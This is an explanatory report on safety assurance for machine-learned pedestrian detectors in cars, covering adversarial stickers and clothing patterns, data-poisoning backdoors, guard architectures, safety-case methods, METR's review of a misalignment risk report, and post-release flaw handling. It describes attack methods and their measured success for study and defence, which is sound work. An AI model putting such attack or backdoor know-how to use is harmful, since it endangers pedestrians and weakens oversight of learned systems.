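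Both replies are sound, but neither shows that the certificate covers the sticker. Small-distance robustness is a reasonable way to compare two versions of a detector or to reject a fragile one. To support a claim about stickers, rain or dark coats, the manufacturer has to test the detector with them.

### From a misread frame to a dangerous manoeuvre

Physical tests first examined whether a printed pattern could fool a real product. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered signs consistently deceived a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. But a misread sign does not necessarily cause an accident, because a car examines many frames a second and a program called a tracker keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next. In a simulator test in *SoK* (2022), patterns hid a stop sign well at close range, but the car still stopped because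 it had already detected the sign from further away and the tracker had kept it in memory.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured this difference between the detector and the whole car. They printed full-size stop signs with five published attack patterns and filmed them along a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They ran four detectors on the videos to get detection rates at each distance. They then simulated a car that detected the sign at those rates, with a tracker, a route planner and a controller driving it at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

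The patterns hid the sign from the detector about 45% of the time on average, but the car did not cross the stop line in any run. The patterns worked poorly at the distances that mattered for braking. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

The researchers then designed new patterns for the distances at which the car still had time to stop. On average, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by about 70 percentage points. The earlier result of zero was therefore due to the weakness of the published patterns and was not evidence that the car could resist attack.

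They also tested a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from object detectors. The table shows how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian, first with the published pattern and then with the redesigned one. YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 are versions of a widely used detector.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20%, then 50% | 0%, then 50% | 0%, then 70% |
| 30 mph | 100%, then 100% | 50%, then 100% | 10%, then 80% |
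| 35 mph | 100%, then 100% | 80%, then 100% | 60%, then 90% |

The average collision rate rose from 47% to 82%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, the detectors are old, and the simulated car relied on its camera. The illustrative car also has only a camera, so the result is more worrying for it than for a car with radar. The effect of speed is plausible for any car, since a faster car has to detect the pedestrian from further away.

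Commercial cars have been harder to deceive with patterns developed on other systems. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four car models by best-selling brands in the United States. Manufacturers keep their detectors secret, so the researchers developed the patterns on public ones. The patterns had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

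One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one who wants the car to detect a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall in only 35% of cases, whereas one that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 65%. The researchers recorded what the cars displayed to the driver, not whether they braked. An attacker may still find it easier to make the illustrative car brake without cause than to stop it from braking, if its tracker has a similarly long memory.

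In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated car stop unnecessarily by hiding a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower printed on pedestrians' T-shirts. One pedestrian wearing the whole picture never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of it and walked along with the car brought it to a full stop in up to half the runs, but had no effect when they stood still. The failures are weak evidence of safety because ten failed attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the attack succeeds less than 26% of the time.

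*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) measured how long a detector missed a real pedestrian with a patterned A4 sheet on their chest, filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. Duration is a better measure than the share of misread frames because a tracker can bridge a short gap but not a long one. However, the test did not involve the car's brakes, and at 7 km/h a car needs very little distance to stop.

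The most worrying results for emergency braking involve no attacker. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, drove production cars towards a pedestrian dummy in different clothing. The cycling news site road.cc reports that a Honda CR-V did not slow down for reflective clothing and that a Mazda CX-5 did not stop for a dummy with reflective strips. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* says it is not clear why the two systems had trouble, and notes that road workers and emergency crews wear similar clothing. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads, although most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

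The tests used ordinary work clothing and real cars with their own brakes. A manufacturer with limited track time should therefore test darkness and common clothes before specially designed patterns.

### Weighting errors by how often they matter

Individual tests do not show how often the detector will be wrong in use. Dong and colleagues estimate this by combining local robustness with the operational profile. Their measure λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input:

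λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + … + Opₘ × λₘ

They divide all possible inputs into small regions called cells. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells so small that all the images in one cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from collected data how often inputs fall into each cell.
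3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the errors.
4. Multiply and add up, carrying along the statistical uncertainty of each estimate.

In practice, each cell is a tiny neighbourhood of similar images, but three large ones with invented numbers show how the weighting works:

| Conditions | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
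| Rain by day | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Dark clothing at dusk | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.38% |

The weighted average error rate is 0.38%, compared with 7% unweighted. More than half of the weighted rate comes from the rarest condition, so the manufacturer should start there.

Weighting can also raise the estimate. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a network sorts points on a square into two classes. The average error over 62,500 cells was 0.30%, but the weighted figure was 0.49%, because the errors were concentrated near the line between the classes, where most of the data lay.

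Photographs have too many possible cells to examine, so engineers test only a random sample. To estimate the operational profile, they first use a second network to compress each image to a few numbers. Dong and colleagues tried this on images from a simulated underwater vehicle and on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. For the robot, adversarial training reduced a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a system less reliable overall, even if it becomes harder to attack.

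The result depends on seven stated assumptions, and three of them deserve particular attention from an assessor:

- **The data represent real use.** Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because developers often collect similar numbers of examples of each category, however common each one is. If the data contain too few dark evenings, the estimate will be too low.
- **The network is better than random guessing in every cell.** This matters for cells without any collected data, where the method takes the network's own most common answer as the correct one. If the detector misses nearly everyone in a certain kind of coat, and nobody has collected pictures of such coats, the method will count these misses as correct answers.
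- **The estimates for different cells are independent.** If one mistake in the data affects many cells in the same direction, the calculated uncertainty will be too small.

The statistical bound accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the assumptions. In the example with the points, the estimate was 0.4891% and the upper bound 0.4899%, which looks precise but shows only that the sampling error is small.

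The measure also treats successive inputs as independent, but successive camera frames are not. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames at random, the chance of missing her in ten frames in a row is one in ten billion. If it misses her because of her coat, it may miss her in all ten. The manufacturer therefore has to convert the error rate per image into an error rate per encounter, and needs recordings of whole encounters to do so.

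To estimate the profile, the manufacturer also has to describe the conditions in measurable terms. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for an automated parking system that brakes when a learned detector finds an obstacle. It divides light, fog, rain, snow and speed into numerical ranges. Twilight, for example, extends from 0.0011 to 10.8 lux, the unit of illumination. With ranges like these, two test teams can reproduce the "dusk" condition in the manufacturer's list of weaknesses.

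Even a perfect estimate of λ applies only to ordinary use, not to someone who wears the sticker on purpose.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*). The missing marks on people with yellow badges gave the example detector such a backdoor.

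Testing the finished detector may not reveal this. If one pedestrian in 100,000 wears a yellow badge, a random test set of 20,000 pedestrians has an 82% chance of containing none. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, the attacker may have removed the marks there too, and the test would then count every missed badge wearer as a correct result. The other measures do not help much either, because a badge changes the image by far more than a certified distance of 0.64 and the operational profile gives badges almost no weight.

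Examining the training data is more effective. Suppose the manufacturer has 500,000 training images and an attacker has altered 500 of them. If a second team independently labels a random sample of 5,000 images, the chance that the sample includes none of the altered images is less than 1%. If the attacker altered only 50 images, the chance rises to 61%. The check also finds only wrong labels. It would miss manipulated images that an attacker added with correct labels, so the manufacturer also needs records of where the images came from and who could change them.

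Researchers have extended certificates to poisoning. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to the training labels instead of the pixels. The method guarantees that a particular answer would have been the same even if an attacker had changed up to a certain number of labels. This is close to what a manufacturer would like to know about the yellow badges, but the guarantee covers only changed labels, and removing the marks from a detector's training images is not quite the same as changing labels.

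### Consistency in current models

Average accuracy can also hide unreliable behaviour in the newest general-purpose models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models, many of which also accept images, on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants.

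Part of this drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each 97% reliable are all correct only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder than a random selection of easy ones, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly. The figures therefore do not measure how often these models fail in everyday use, but they do show that a high score on a single try is poor evidence of reliability on a task that has to succeed every time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test within six months, so the numbers may soon be out of date.

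The right measure depends on what happens after a wrong answer. Consistency matters most if a program acts on every answer immediately. The illustrative car's camera gives the detector many chances to see a person, and a tracker can fill in scattered misses. A detector that misses 3% of frames at random may therefore be harmless, while one that misses every frame in 3% of encounters would be deadly. Requiring every frame in an encounter to be right would rate the first detector worse than the second. For emergency braking, the manufacturer should instead count the encounters in which the detector misses a person for too long.

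Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, also found many errors that models share. All the models failed the same 61.8% of the counting tasks and the same 37.2% of the text-recognition tasks. Some overlap is inevitable when even the best model solves only 27.5% of the counting tasks, so this does not prove that the models have a common defect. These models are not pedestrian detectors, but two detectors trained on similar pictures may also miss the same people. A manufacturer that plans to add a second detector as a safeguard should therefore measure how often both fail together instead of multiplying their error rates.

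### Severity scores for attacks on models

Security teams will want to rank attacks on models alongside other flaws, and many will use CVSS, whose categories fit these attacks badly. For example, none of the four attack vectors describes somebody wearing a sticker who walks past a camera. If the attack is easy and the loss of integrity is high, the version 3.1 score is 4.6 with the physical vector and 7.5 with the network vector.

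The problem is greater for a language model. Suppose a certain wording makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions that it should refuse. One analyst may decide that the data are still confidential, the software is unaltered and the service is available, so the impact and the score are both zero. Another may regard the forbidden answer as a serious loss of integrity and give a score of 7.5. Both can defend their choice, so the score depends mainly on how the analyst interprets "integrity".

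CVSS also has no metric for how often an attack works. An attack with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. An attacker may be able to make 20 tries against a chatbot in a few minutes but may get only one against a moving car.

Foundjem and colleagues propose a score that a neural network calculates from information about the code, the model and known threats. They collected 93 threats from incident databases and research papers, and checked the scores against published vulnerabilities and the costs of real incidents. Such a score could combine more information than a fixed formula, but it depends on past records, few of which concern flaws in models. The scoring network is also a learned component, so an assessor would have to decide how far to trust it.

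For a safety decision, the test results themselves are more useful than a single score. The manufacturer's entry for the sticker could look like this, with invented numbers:

- Effect on the detector: it misses the wearer in 60% of frames between 10 and 30 metres.
- Effect on the car: no braking in 4 of 50 runs at 40 km/h, which means a true rate between about 2% and 19% with 95% confidence.
- Attacker's knowledge: a complete copy of the detector.
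- Attempts: one for each passing car.
- Conditions: dry road, daylight, one pedestrian, detector version 3.2.

An assessor can see from this entry that nobody has tested the sticker at night, and that a better pattern might succeed more often.

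## Arguing that a system with a learned component is safe

An assessor with separate test results for dusk, stickers and dark coats still has to decide whether the car is safe enough. The argument for the brake controller rested on a written specification and on code that analysts could read, but the pedestrian detector has neither. Safety engineers have two main strategies for such components, and most real arguments need some of both. They can build confidence in the detector itself by justifying how they specified, trained and tested it, or surround it with simpler equipment that keeps its errors from causing harm.

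### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York that follows the first strategy. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, demonstrate it on a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. Each stage produces one part of the safety case:

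1. **Scope.** The engineers work out what the car needs from the detector. They start from the number of stop signs a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles, then allow for how many signs the car passes and how many camera frames show each one. In the example, the detector has to find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It may report a non-existent sign on the route in less than 1% of frames.
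2. **Requirements for the model.** The engineers translate these needs into a score that developers can measure. They require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false detections and inaccurate positions. The model has to keep this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage to the sign and objects covering it.
3. **Data.** The images have to be relevant, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign and complete with respect to the conditions. The example team has German images, so it removes signs that do not exist in Britain. It also has too little heavy rain and adds synthetic images.
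4. **Training.** The developers record each design choice and the reason for it. Several candidate models meet the requirements, and they choose the one with the best compromise between missed and false signs.
5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on images that the developers never used. They add hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and measure how thick the fog can get before the score falls below 0.90.
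6. **Deployment.** The car's computer may need a compressed model that stores its numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the tests on that computer.

An assessor can trace the 0.90 back to the signs a human driver would miss and challenge any step in between. The most doubtful step is probably the use of a single score. A model can improve on position, miss more signs and still get the same score, so the team has to show separately that 0.90 is enough for all three needs. Completeness also takes a lot of work, because the listed conditions have 1,728 combinations and the team needs images of every one that can occur on a road.

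Other teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and pedestrian braking. This is evidence that engineers can carry out the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it, and one question they leave open is how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective.

### Attackers in AMLAS

AMLAS covers deliberate attack mainly in its fifth stage. Testers should collect challenging images with an "adversarial mindset", and for some networks they can prove that small changes to an image will not alter the output. But this mindset means looking for realistic hard cases, such as fog, rather than thinking like someone who wants the car to fail. The engineers do not describe an attacker, or what one wants or can reach, in any of the six stages.

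This omission affects the earlier stages too. In the second stage, the engineers require the detector to cope with a sign that is 10% covered. A sticker designed to deceive the detector might cover the same area, and tests with leaves and mud provide little evidence of how the detector would respond to it. In the third, the team checks random samples for labelling mistakes, which is weak protection against a small amount of poisoned data. In the fourth, the example team starts from a network that others trained for an autonomous truck, and any backdoor in that network could survive the retraining. A manufacturer that uses AMLAS therefore has to describe its assumed attackers in the first stage and consider them in every later one.

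### A complete published case

Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, their simulated emergency braking system. They published the whole safety case, with its 34 items of evidence, along with the software and 185 gigabytes of images. Few manufacturers let outsiders examine a case in this detail.

SMIRK brakes only after a series of checks. The radar first has to find an object that the car would hit within four seconds. The detector then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The anomaly detector, a second network, compresses the image by about 97% and then tries to reconstruct it. Because its developers trained it on ordinary scenes, it reconstructs those well, and a large reconstruction error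 suggests an unfamiliar scene.

The developers call these last checks a safety cage. The cage can prevent ghost braking, but it cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because it receives an image only after a detection. The developers had judged missed pedestrians to be a more severe hazard than ghost braking, and the cage can make that hazard worse. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object permanently, so a single wrong rejection could keep the car from braking for a person even if the detector detects them in every later frame.

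The evidence was gathered carefully but is thin in places. The developers trained the detector on three simulated people, and engineers from another company tested it on three others: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. This separation is good practice because a detector that had only memorised its training figures would fail the test. But the test covers only three figures, however many images the testers use.

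To test the complete system, the team described 2,430 combinations of conditions such as the pedestrian's position, speed and clothing. It chose 25 so that every pair of conditions occurs at least once, and repeated each with small random variations. These tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

The training data also don't meet the requirements, which call for images of people at every pace from standing still to running. In all the scenarios that produced the images of pedestrians, the person moves at 1 to 4 metres a second. The tests of the complete system might reveal the problem, but only a handful of their scenarios include people who stand still.

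Scoring also causes difficulties. The testers count a detection as false if the box the detector draws around a person overlaps too little with the correct one. Borg and colleagues show examples in which the box is too small or too large but braking would have been the right response. Image scores can therefore make a detector look less safe than it is, and the tests with a simulated car are more relevant evidence.

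The case covers a country road in clear daylight, a speed of up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. It assumes no other traffic and does not consider attacks. The developers consider their evidence sufficient within these limits. A manufacturer could reuse the argument's structure for a real car, but very little of the evidence.

### Guards around the component

Adelard, the consultancy that developed the Claims-Argument-Evidence notation, wrote templates for both strategies under a contract with the British defence laboratory Dstl. In the template for a learned sensor, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) combine confidence from the sensor's development with confidence from real and simulated trials. They expected that this would usually not be enough for the sensors of the time, so another template adds a monitor. The monitor consists of guards, which detect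 that something may be wrong, and recovery functions, which then return the system to a safe state.

The template has three kinds of guard:

- An environment guard checks whether the component is working in conditions it can handle. In the illustrative car, a simple light sensor could report that the road is darker than anything in the detector's tests.
- A health guard looks for signs that the component itself is struggling, for example that its answer changes when the image changes slightly.
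- A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with fixed limits. It could reject a report of a pedestrian who moves at 80 km/h.

Darkness is easy to measure, but an environment guard may also have to recognise subtler differences from the training data. One approach is to train the network to report a confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, along with its prediction *P*. During training, the developers calculate the error from a mixture of the prediction and the correct answer *T*:

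cP + (1 − c)T

If the correct answer is 1 and the network predicts 0.2, full confidence leaves the value at 0.2, while a confidence of 0.25 raises it to 0.8. The network can therefore reduce its error by reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and a separate penalty discourages it from doing so every time. Because the reported confidence is not a probability, engineers have to test to find the level below which the car should no longer rely on the detector, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. Bloomfield and colleagues also doubt that this guard is enough on its own, because it is part of the network it is supposed to check.

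A health guard can make many altered copies of an image, changing mainly the features that most influenced the network's answer, and count how often the answer stays the same. This requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings. However, a detector may give the same wrong answer for every copy of an unfamiliar scene, so an environment guard is still needed even when the health guard gives a good result.

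Behaviour guards are the easiest to understand, but they often help least with perception because a wrong output can look normal. If a pedestrian detector misses someone standing on the road, it reports an empty road, which is also an ordinary correct output.

The recovery function can be just as hard to design as the guard. A self-driving car can slow down or stop when its sensors become unreliable. In the example car, which a person drives, the system may only be able to warn the driver that automatic braking is unavailable. The warning is accurate, but pedestrians at dusk still lack the protection that the safety case addresses.

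### Trusting the simpler part

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that an assurance case should rely on learned components as little as possible, because testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. For conventional software, engineers make up for this by examining the design. If their analysis leaves them 95% confident that a program contains no faults, and the program then runs for *n* hours without failing, they can expect roughly another 10*n* hours without failure. Nobody understands how a learned detector works well enough to justify that initial confidence, so the same *n* hours without failure support a much weaker conclusion.

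Guarding a learned component works best where the guard itself needs no learned perception. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can check this and take over the controls if necessary, however strangely the learned pilot behaves, so the safety case rests on that equipment.

A road offers no such simple boundary, because a guard has to detect what is in front of the car. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unattractive choice. A guard without learned perception can be analysed thoroughly, but it detects danger late and can do little except brake hard. Adding learned perception lets the guard react earlier and more gently, but raises the same doubts about it as about the component it guards.

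One proposal is to build the system in layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits and a third shuts it down. In a self-driving car, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple backup would brake hard at the last moment. Between these two layers, a different learned system that identifies the object only as an obstacle could change lanes early. This middle layer is meant to make harsh braking by the backup rare, and the safety case does not have to depend on it.

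In the illustrative car, the driver is the main system and the emergency braking is the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby want the last layer to be built conventionally, but in this car the last layer is the braking, which contains the learned detector. Their reasoning implies that the car needs a further guard, or that its manufacturer should claim only modest reliability for the braking.

Engineers who prefer to improve the learned component can reply that a crude guard is also dangerous, since sudden braking can kill. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit and that many systems will combine them. But they object to taking credit in the safety case for careful training and testing without good reason to believe that failures will stay below a stated rate.

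### Shared blind spots

Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million demands if their failures were independent. The template includes a similar example, in which five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time and a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. But if half of each sensor's errors come from the same scenes, such as dark coats at dusk, in which all five are wrong together, the majority is right only about 95% of the time, and adding more such sensors will not raise that much.

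According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers have no feasible way to validate independence, but they can justify modest confidence in it and look for signs that it is absent. Some situations are hard to interpret, and different systems tend to fail in the same ones.

Combining sensors can also introduce new failures. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the sensors' classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so the tracker never determined her path. The car's method of combining sensors was particularly poor. Newer methods are better, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no way to provide assurance for those either.

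Adelard's templates come with tables of defeaters, many of which the authors collected in workshops with outside experts. A selection is useful as a checklist for the illustrative car:

| Defeater | Suggested remedies | In the illustrative car |
|---|---|---|
| The trials miss critical situations | Use past incidents to design tests; analyse which cases the tests cover | Nobody has tested reflective work clothing |
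| The simulation is not realistic enough | Combine simulations of different quality; run focused real trials | Simulated coats may reflect headlights wrongly |
| The performance measures do not measure safety | Justify the link between measure and harm | Accuracy per image says little about missed encounters |
| The sensor and guard are not independent enough | Use different inputs and computers, or allow for the dependence | A guard that uses the same camera is blinded by the same sun |
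| The guard is too sensitive or not sensitive enough | Analyse both kinds of error for the whole system | More guards can mean more ghost braking |
| The guard is too slow | Simplify it; raise an alert when it falls behind | Extra checks delay the start of braking |

The remedies are mostly general, and several amount to "do more testing". They are weakest against attacks. The authors say the lack of a suitable attacker model is outside the monitor template's scope and refer readers to separate security guidance. They list poisoned data as a possible doubt about the sensor's training, but their summary table has no remedy for it. They also mention that an attacker could deliberately trigger a guard. In the example car, someone could switch off the emergency braking by shining a lamp at the light sensor or covering it.

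### An argument for the detector and a guard

The illustrative car has only a camera, so suppose that its manufacturer adds a radar guard. The guard is a conventional program that requests braking at the last moment for any solid object in the car's path, without trying to identify it. The figures in this fragment are invented, and the brake controller has its own argument:

- Claim 1: at speeds up to 50 km/h, the car fails to request braking in time in at most 1 in 500 encounters with a pedestrian in its path.
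- Argument: a request from either the detector or the guard is enough, so claim 1 is true if claims 2, 3 and 4 are true.
- Claim 2: the detector and the guard both fail in at most 1 in 500 test encounters. Evidence: they both failed in 12 of 10,000 encounters on a track and in a simulator, which supports the claim with 95% confidence.
- Claim 3: the encounters match the mix of light, weather, clothing and movement on real roads. Evidence: a comparison with recordings from 300 cars.
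- Claim 4: the guard in the car is the one the engineers tested, and it uses none of the detector's data. Evidence: a comparison of the installed program and a design review.

A separate claim has to cover ghost braking:

- Claim 5: the car requests braking without cause at most once in 500,000 kilometres. Evidence: 1.5 million kilometres with the brake requests going only to a recorder, and not one unnecessary request.

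In the first draft, the engineers multiplied the detector's failure rate, 1% of encounters, by the guard's, 5%, and estimated that both would fail in 1 in 2,000 encounters. A reviewer objected that both might miss the same people. The counts confirmed this, because both failed in 12 of 10,000 encounters, when independent failures would have coincided in about 5. Both had difficulty detecting children who stepped out between parked cars. The engineers replaced the multiplication with the joint count, which resolved the defeater.

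Another defeater remains open. A third of the training images came from a company that no longer exists, and nobody can establish who had access to them. Somebody could have taught the detector to ignore people with yellow badges. Many of the simulated encounters use images from the same company, so the tests might not reveal it. The engineers relabelled a sample and found nothing suspicious, but this does not rule out tampering.

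While this defeater is open, the case should show claims 1 and 2 as unsupported. If the backdoor exists, only the guard protects a person with a yellow badge, and it fails in 5% of encounters, 25 times the permitted rate. In ordinary use, this would hardly affect the total because few pedestrians wear such badges. But someone who knew about the backdoor could give a badge to a particular victim.

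The manufacturer can retrain the detector without the doubtful images, improve the guard, or accept the risk and record who accepted it and why. For a car that will sell in large numbers, retraining is the most convincing choice, although the team would then have to repeat the 10,000 encounters.

### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two documents set out what a manufacturer's safety case should cover. One is UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and now in its third edition, dated 2023. It requires a structured safety case but largely lets developers choose how to support each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby point to its extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, measurements that warn when a claim may no longer hold. For example, if a car should stay at least a metre from pedestrians, frequent violations can reveal a dirty sensor or a fleet-wide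 flaw before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 is intended for vehicles that operate without a human driver, which excludes the illustrative car, but that car's manufacturer could still borrow from it.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies more directly, because it covers AI in ordinary production road vehicles. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, justify their data, test the component, present an assurance argument and plan for monitoring in use. AMLAS influenced the specification. ISO published it in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is provisional and not a full international standard.

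Neither document sets a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. A manufacturer can therefore comply with both and still have to persuade an assessor that missing 1 in 500 pedestrians is good enough.

### General-purpose AI

Unlike a pedestrian detector, which has one purpose, a general-purpose model may both write software and answer medical questions, and its developers do not know all the systems that other companies will build around it.

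*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) breaks conventional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do, analyse hazards, derive safety requirements and check that these requirements address the hazards. They then specify the system, verify that it meets the requirements and assemble the assurance case. Specification and verification are difficult for any learned component. For a general-purpose model, the first five steps are also difficult because they depend on the application. Difficulty in these early steps is worrying because, by Bloomfield and Rushby's account, accidents with modern aircraft have come from flawed requirements and never from failed verification.

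Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for relying on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. The frameworks' main remedy is to adjust the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. Building a product with a single purpose avoids part of this problem. A system that gives medical advice never needs to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its developers can block such requests outside the model.

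Researchers have extended the safety case in several ways to cover these systems. In 2025, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument for AI of any kind, from narrow to general-purpose. They want a case to weigh safety together with concerns such as privacy and fairness, connect technical evidence with the social setting, and keep to established safety practice. This widens the argument to the whole system and the people it affects, but it does not make the model's behaviour easier to predict.

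Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and derived types of claims, arguments and evidence that can be combined in reusable safety case templates. They address three common difficulties: developers discover what a model can do only after training it, there is often no correct answer to test against, and a supplier may change the model without notice. Their case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Bids seldom have one correct ranking, so the developers of such a system might argue that it does no worse than the existing process. Such comparisons are practical, but Lee and colleagues note that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines were never formally certified. A system that does no worse than its baseline may therefore still perform poorly.

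Driving systems have also begun to use models that combine vision, language and action, so that passengers can give the car instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. It divides each claim by situation, such as reversing, overtaking or waiting at an intersection, and applies the patterns to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator. An instruction to reverse may be safe in an empty driveway but deadly if a child is behind the car. The system can reject that instruction only if it detects the child, so all the doubts about perception also apply to this argument. The paper leaves instructions designed to deceive the system to future work.

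For the most capable models, developers have often argued that a model cannot cause the harm in question. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the AI company Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

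METR therefore agreed that the risk was low but did not accept that the report had ruled out misalignment. How long that conclusion holds depends on what supports it, because an argument from limited capability can fail with the next model, while good safeguards might also contain a more capable successor.

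## Keeping the assessment valid after release

A car's safety case can turn out to be false even if the manufacturer changes nothing. Suppose an assessor agrees in January that only the manufacturer can install brake software. In June, a researcher uses an overlong message to get altered software past the signature check. The claim was already false in January, but nobody knew about the flaw.

A true claim can also become false, for example when new tools make an attack easier. Both problems are becoming more common as AI models find flaws faster. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which helped deal with flaws in the web programming language PHP, expects similar findings to increase sharply within months. Defenders will have little time to prepare if attackers' tools are almost as good as the models that find the flaws.

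### From a report to a reissued case

A manufacturer that learns of a possible flaw after release has to work through these steps:

1. Receive the report. The manufacturer confirms receipt and tries to reproduce the problem on the version that the reporter names.
2. Find the claims it affects. Engineers mark these claims, and every claim that depends on them, as unsupported. They also check whether other products contain the same part.
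3. Decide on interim limits. Until a fix is ready, the manufacturer can switch off a function, disconnect the product from a network or restrict its use. It has to show that the limit is not more dangerous than the flaw.
4. Develop the fix.
5. Re-verify. Engineers repeat every test whose result the change could have altered, and try to defeat the fix. In the process that OpenAI proposes, testers use the most capable AI models to look for ways around a patch.
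6. Reissue the case. The new version names the software it covers and the person who approved it, and the manufacturer checks how many products in use have the fix.

Security engineers want to finish quickly because attackers can use the flaw until the fix is installed, but safety engineers want time for the fifth step because a hurried change to brake software can kill someone even without an attack.

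### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, a magazine described how researchers had remotely taken control of a Jeep, including its brakes and steering. The manufacturer, FCA US, had known about the underlying flaw for 18 months. The chronology that FCA US (2015) gave the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, includes these events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Testers hired to attack the car's radio find a communications port that accepts commands from anyone |
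| July 2014 | New cars leave the factory with the port closed |
| 16 July 2015 | An update becomes available for cars already sold |
| 21 July 2015 | NHTSA asks for a safety recall |
| 23 July 2015 | The mobile network operator finishes blocking the port nationwide, and FCA US agrees to a recall |

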